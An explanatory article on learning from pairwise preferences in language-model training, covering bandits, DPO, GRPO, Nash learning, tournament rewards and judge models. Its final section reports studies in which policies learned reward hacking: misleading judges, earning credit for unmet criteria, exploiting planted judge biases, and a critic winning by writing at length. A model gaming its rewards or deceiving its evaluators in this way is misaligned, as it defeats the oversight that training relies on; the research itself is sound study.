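In a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), a learner pulls one lever at a time and sees how much it pays. In a duelling bandit problem, the learner picks two levers and sees only which one wins. The learner has to find the best lever while choosing bad ones as rarely as possible.

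Researchers judge the learner by its regret, which here means how far its choices fall short of the best option. Suppose the best option, A, beats B 60% of the time and C 80% of the time. These rates exceed an even split by 0.1 and 0.3, so a duel between B and C has a regret of 0.2, the average of the two. A duel between A and itself has no regret but teaches the learner nothing. A good learner keeps testing options it is unsure about, but less and less often, so its total regret grows ever more slowly.

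This measure assumes that there is a best option. "Best" can mean several things:

| Name | What it means | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | Beats every other option more than half the time | May not exist |
| Borda winner | Has the highest average win rate | Depends on which other options are included |
| Maximal lottery | A random mixture that no option beats more than half the time | May give different answers at random |

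If Bradley–Terry scores reproduce every win rate and one option has the highest score, that option is best in all three senses. Otherwise, the three senses can conflict.

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study learning from comparisons for language models. In each round, the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from the starting model, and an evaluator picks the better one. The learner fits a preference model to all the comparisons so far, then switches to the policy that would be best if the fitted model were exactly right.

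Most bandit methods add a bonus for trying uncertain options, because otherwise a learner might abandon a good one after an unlucky start. Wu and colleagues prove that the penalty for moving away from the starting model makes this bonus unnecessary. If rewards or win rates lie between 0 and 1, the best policy never changes a response's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so no response disappears. Total regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, whereas earlier bounds for general preferences grew with the square root. But the new bound also contains the factor e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so it is loose when the penalty is weak.

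### Removing the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, goes straight from comparisons to the policy. It starts from the formula for the best policy under the penalty:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

We can therefore work backwards from a policy to the rewards for which it would be the best choice. We don't know Z, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

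loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

The loss contains only probabilities that the two language models can calculate. Suppose the starting model gives response A 80% of the time and B 20%, β is 1, and evaluators prefer B 88% of the time. The loss is lowest when the policy gives B 65% of the time, because ln(0.65/0.2) − ln(0.35/0.8) = 2, and σ(2) is 88%. A reward model fitted to the same comparisons would give B a reward 2 higher than A's and lead to the same policy.

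DPO is simpler than standard RLHF, but its loss only measures the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's. If both responses start at 10% probability, and training lowers the chosen one to 8% and the rejected one to 1%, the loss falls. The 11 percentage points they lose go to responses that may not appear in any comparison. The penalty also fails to limit the gap between the two when every verdict on a pair favors the same response, because widening the gap then always lowers the loss, whatever the value of β. In practice, engineers stop training early to limit the gap.

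### Learning from differences in reward

In its basic form, DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons. Policy gradient methods sample new responses from the policy as it changes. The ordinary version moves the policy in the direction

average of r(y) × ∇log π(y)

where ∇log π(y) is the change to the network's parameters that makes response y more likely. A pairwise policy gradient draws two responses to the same prompt and uses only the difference between their rewards:

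average of ½ × [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] × [∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂)]

The two directions are the same on average. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. In two of them, a response's reward multiplies its own ∇log π, and after halving, they add up to the ordinary gradient. In the other two, one response's reward multiplies the other's ∇log π. These average to zero, because the responses are independent and ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's responses. (Probabilities always add up to one, so the policy can't make everything more likely at once.)

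The pairwise version is less noisy when rewards share a large constant. If two responses score 101 and 100, the ordinary method makes whichever one it samples more likely, with an update weighted by about 100. It needs many samples before these updates cancel and leave the useful difference of 1. The pairwise method uses that difference directly. It also works without scores, because an evaluator's verdict can replace the difference, with +1 if y₁ wins and −1 if y₂ does. The policy then learns to beat its own current responses more often.

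### Groups of responses

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends this idea from pairs to groups. The policy writes several responses to one prompt, a judge or a program scores each, and the algorithm calculates

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), normally trains a second network to predict the expected reward for each prompt. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. Subtracting this average from a response's reward gives the same result as averaging the differences between its reward and that of every member of the group. So apart from dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO follows the pairwise gradient over all the pairs in the group.

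Suppose four responses score 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so the advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. The best response is strongly reinforced even though its score is low. Scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 would give the same advantages, so dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about how much better the best response was.

Scoring attempts relative to each other helps an agent that is still failing at everything, as long as the scores differ. If four attempts to fix a program all fail the tests, they all score zero and the agent learns nothing. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has the coding agent's own model compare the failed attempts, judging whether each searched the right part of the code, made plausible edits and failed in a way it could recover from. It compares successful attempts separately, and limits how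 much the comparisons can change the scores so that every pass stays above every failure. Without a test that separates passes from failures, group-relative training rewards the least bad of several wrong answers, such as the smallest of several overdoses, as readily as the best of several correct ones.

### When nothing beats everything else

Suppose evaluators compare three responses to a prompt, which we can call rock, paper and scissors:

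| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | – | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| Paper | 90% | – | 40% | 65% |
| Scissors | 40% | 60% | – | 50% |

No answer wins a majority of comparisons against each of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner. If evaluators compare all pairs equally often, paper gets the highest Bradley–Terry score because it has the highest average win rate. A policy that maximised this score would always answer "paper", although evaluators prefer scissors to paper 60% of the time.

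Another approach treats the comparison as a zero-sum game. Two players each submit a response, and the player whose response the evaluator prefers wins. A policy is an equilibrium of this game if no opponent can beat it more than half the time. Such a policy always exists when there are finitely many possible responses, though it may have to choose among them at random.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, each option beats one rival and loses to the other by the same margin, so the equilibrium plays each a third of the time. Here the margins differ. Paper leads rock by 40 points over an even split, while the other two leads are only 10. For the mixture to be unbeatable, each option must win exactly half the time against it:

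1. Scissors leads paper by 10 and trails rock by 10. These cancel if paper and rock are equally likely.
2. Rock leads scissors by 10 and trails paper by 40. These cancel if scissors is four times as likely as paper.

The equilibrium policy therefore plays scissors two-thirds of the time, and rock and paper one-sixth of the time each. We can look for this equilibrium by training the policy against a copy of itself. If training converges, it converges to an equilibrium, but a policy that only learns to beat its latest opponent may cycle from rock to paper to scissors forever.

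Munos and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2023 under the name Nash learning from human feedback. Their method looks for the policy with the highest win rate against its toughest opponent. In the version that Wu and colleagues analyse, both players are penalised for moving away from the starting model, and there is exactly one equilibrium. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that without the penalty, the method produces a maximal lottery, which voting theorists had studied since the 1960s. The proof assumes that people who are indifferent between two responses choose at random.

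No fixed response or other policy beats the equilibrium more than half the time. If a Condorcet winner exists, the equilibrium always gives that response. Every response it uses is also defensible in a weak sense, because no alternative does better against every possible rival. For instance, paper beats rock, but rock does better than paper against scissors.

### The colour experiments

*Jackpot!* tested these methods by asking a small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, for its favourite colour. The researchers invented populations with known preferences and sampled 2,048 comparisons from each. They trained one copy of the model with ordinary RLHF and another with a self-play method that approximates a maximal lottery:

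| Population | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Three prefer blue to red, two prefer red to blue | Blue | Blue |
| The same people, with green ranked directly below red by everyone | Red | Blue |
| Three people whose preferences form a cycle | One colour, green in this run | Each colour about a third of the time |

The first two rows show the colours that each model gave almost every time. In the cycle, small chance effects in training broke the tie, so RLHF converged on a colour that was no better than the others.

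The results match the theory, but the task had only three possible answers, each one word long, and the researchers knew every preference. The results don't show that self-play finds an equilibrium among the countless long answers to a real question. Cycles also may not matter much in practice, since votes on Chatbot Arena differed only slightly from what a single set of scores would predict.

### Objections to the equilibrium

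A random mixture can be unwelcome, for example when two patients ask the same medical question and get conflicting advice. In the example above, the policy still answers "rock" one time in six, although 90% of evaluators prefer paper. Always giving the most common response in the mixture would avoid this but lose the guarantee, because every fixed response in a cycle loses to another. Variety is easier to defend for questions of taste, where a uniform split between colours reflects a divided population better than always choosing green.

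If each vote counts the same, the game's payoffs also don't reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 of 100 evaluators slightly prefer A, and 40 strongly prefer B. A wins the vote, so the equilibrium always gives A. Evaluators could instead report the strength of each preference on a scale from −1 to 1, and these scores would become the payoffs. If a slight preference counts as 0.1 and a strong one as 1, A's average payoff against B is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.34, so the equilibrium gives B. But this works only if a score of 1 represents the same strength of preference for different people.

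Dropping the assumption of a single score per response also requires more data. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares a model that estimates every pair separately with one that gives each response a score. When scores fit people's preferences, the scoring model can pool all the comparisons that involve a response. With K responses and the same number of judgments, the upper bound on the first model's largest error is about √K times as large, or 10 times for 100 responses. A policy in training may exploit those errors. These are upper bounds in a simplified setting, so the actual difference could be smaller.

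### Tournaments between attempts

When no program can check an attempt at a task, engineers usually ask a language model to score it. In *ArenaRL* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues at Alibaba argue that this stops working as the policy improves. The attempts become more alike, so their scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. The judge's random errors may then be as large as the real differences, and dividing by the standard deviation to compute advantages enlarges both. Scores of 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, even if the judge would reverse the order when scoring the same attempts again.

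*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) found similar bunching when two judge models evaluated descriptions of simulated spacecraft landings. Both judges were more accurate when comparing landings than when scoring them. The stronger judge gave so many scores of 0 and 9 that half the pairs were tied, but only 2.7% were tied when it ranked the landings directly.

One way to score a group of attempts is to compare every pair and use each attempt's win rate as its score. That takes 28 comparisons for eight attempts and 120 for sixteen. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer comparisons because it compares every attempt with a single "pivot" from the same group. A judge can also rank the whole group at once, as in *AffectOmni* (2026).

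Zhang and colleagues use a knockout tournament. The policy makes one attempt without random sampling, and the judge compares each of the others with it to set the seeding. The strongest seeds then meet the weakest, so good attempts are less likely to eliminate each other early. The judge sees each pair in both orders. For N attempts, this takes 2(N − 1) comparisons, or 14 for a group of eight. The final ranking becomes

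reward = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

where the winner has rank 0. The winner gets 1 and the last attempt gets 0, whether they differ a lot or hardly at all.

The researchers tested five formats on travel planning, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Two other judge models compared its plans with reference plans:

| Training method | Comparisons for eight attempts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
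| Compare with one attempt | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | About 24 in theory | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout did almost as well as comparing every pair, with half the compute. In the main comparison, it reached a win rate of 41.8%. GRPO with absolute scores reached 16.4%, which was no improvement on the starting model. Across three writing benchmarks, the knockout averaged 80.3 and GRPO averaged 73.6.

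These gaps probably overstate the advantage of comparisons. During training, the tournament judge received each agent's reasoning and tool use, whereas the judge for GRPO received only the final answer. The travel test also used comparisons, which may favour a policy trained on them, although the tournament method also did better on the writing tests, which used scores. *ArenaFlow* (2026) keeps the tournament but uses its result as a starting point for assigning credit within each attempt.

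### Judges that learn from pairs but score single answers

A judge that scores each answer separately needs only one evaluation per answer, but training it usually requires ratings. Two groups trained such judges on comparisons instead. In both methods, the judge is a language model that writes a critique before scoring, and reinforcement learning rewards scores that agree with people's choices.

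*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) has the judge score the chosen and the rejected response several times each. A score for the chosen response earns a reward if it is above the rejected response's average, and a score for the rejected response earns a reward if it is below the chosen response's average. For example, if the chosen response averages 7.1 and the rejected one 5.2, scoring the chosen response 8.2 earns a reward, but scoring it 4.3 earns nothing. The judge also writes some of its own criteria for each prompt.

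The researchers trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on the same data for comparison:

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 86.3% | 70.3% |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 84.3% | 78.7% |
| Bradley–Terry, 14B | 89.9% | 70.9% |
| PaTaRM, 14B | 87.2% | 80.3% |

Bradley–Terry did better than PaTaRM on RewardBench but much worse on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads the judge. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with PaTaRM raised its average score on the instruction-following test IFEval from 40.1 to 49.2. Training with an existing Bradley–Terry reward model gave 46.7, and DPO gave 46.3. The comparison with the Bradley–Terry model doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because that model came from a different group and used different data.

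*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same idea and compares it with a judge that sees both answers. Three 32-billion-parameter models were trained on the same 21,000 preferences. Averaged over the RM-Bench and JudgeBench tests, the pairwise judge scored 77.7%, IRPM, which judges each answer separately, 77.1%, and Bradley–Terry 71.6%. IRPM was also much more efficient to use. For eight responses to a prompt, it needed 8 evaluations, while one pairwise judge needed 32 comparisons. Compared with another pairwise judge, it cut the judging time for each training step from 560 seconds to 210. IRPM took 22 hours longer to train but saved 61 hours in policy training.

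Training on IRPM's scores raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 47.9% to 54.0%. Averaging four evaluations of each answer raised it to 56.6%, higher than with either pairwise judge.

The two studies reached different conclusions about how to reward a judge for larger gaps between scores. When Song and colleagues made the reward rise smoothly with the gap, the judge pushed its scores to the extremes and training collapsed. A fixed reward for any score on the right side of the other group's average worked best. But when Jian and colleagues used a fixed reward, their 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed, and a slightly higher reward for gaps above 2 kept it stable. Their reward had only two levels, so it couldn't encourage ever-wider gaps, which may be why it avoided the collapse that Song and colleagues saw. *RUBRIC-ARROW*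 (2026) also compares each score with the other response's average, but trains the model that writes the criteria as well.

A judge model trained on comparisons can score a single answer, but the comparisons don't determine where zero falls on its scale, so an answer that scores 6 may not be good enough to release.

### Which rewards are easier to exploit

Evidence from 2026 doesn't support the idea that comparisons generally make a judge harder to fool, although seeing a correct answer next to a wrong one could expose the mistake.

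Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested training on comparisons at Google DeepMind, using mathematics problems with checkable answers. A weaker model judged the policy's solutions without access to the correct answers. It either judged each solution separately or chose between two, in which case the chosen solution got a reward of 1 and the other 0. With the same total number of judgments, the policy learned to exploit the comparisons faster than the separate judgments. The researchers explain that comparisons trained the policy more efficiently towards whatever the judge preferred, and the judge preferred some solutions for reasons other than correctness. The experiment was preliminary, and they didn't study the solutions in detail.

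Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that policies exploited rewards in much the same way whether the rewards came from scores or comparisons. They trained small judges to imitate a larger one, then used the small judges to train policies. When a small judge gave its verdict without reasoning, its rewards kept rising while the larger judge's ratings of the policy fell. When the small judge reasoned first, the policy learned to write outputs that misled the larger judge too. Training with comparisons took about six times as long as training with scores.

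Other results favour comparisons. In *ReinDriveGen* (2026), a system that generates driving scenes, training on absolute scores sometimes produced visual artefacts that exploited the reward, while training on win rates gave more realistic vehicles. The evidence is a visual comparison of examples. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues theoretically for preference models that assess several aspects of quality separately. With such a model, a policy doesn't benefit overall from exploiting one aspect, but the proof assumes that the policy loses more on the other aspects than it gains.

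Absolute scores have problems too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on scores from a weak and a strong judge, and both gave credit for criteria that a panel of other models judged unmet. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, reports that with a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. The review also describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two.

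The algorithm that turns scores into updates also matters. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter model exploited a deliberately faulty reward more slowly when trained with GRPO than with two similar algorithms. The paper's explanation is that dividing by the group's standard deviation weakens extreme rewards. But the same division amplifies noise when scores are close together. With an 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO was not clearly better than one of the two alternatives.

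Kenton and colleagues had more success by adding a critic, which argued against each solution before the judge decided. The judge's accuracy stayed stable for much longer. At its best, the policy solved 74.7% of unseen problems, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. They had to limit critiques to 150 words because in early tests the critic learned to win by writing at length.
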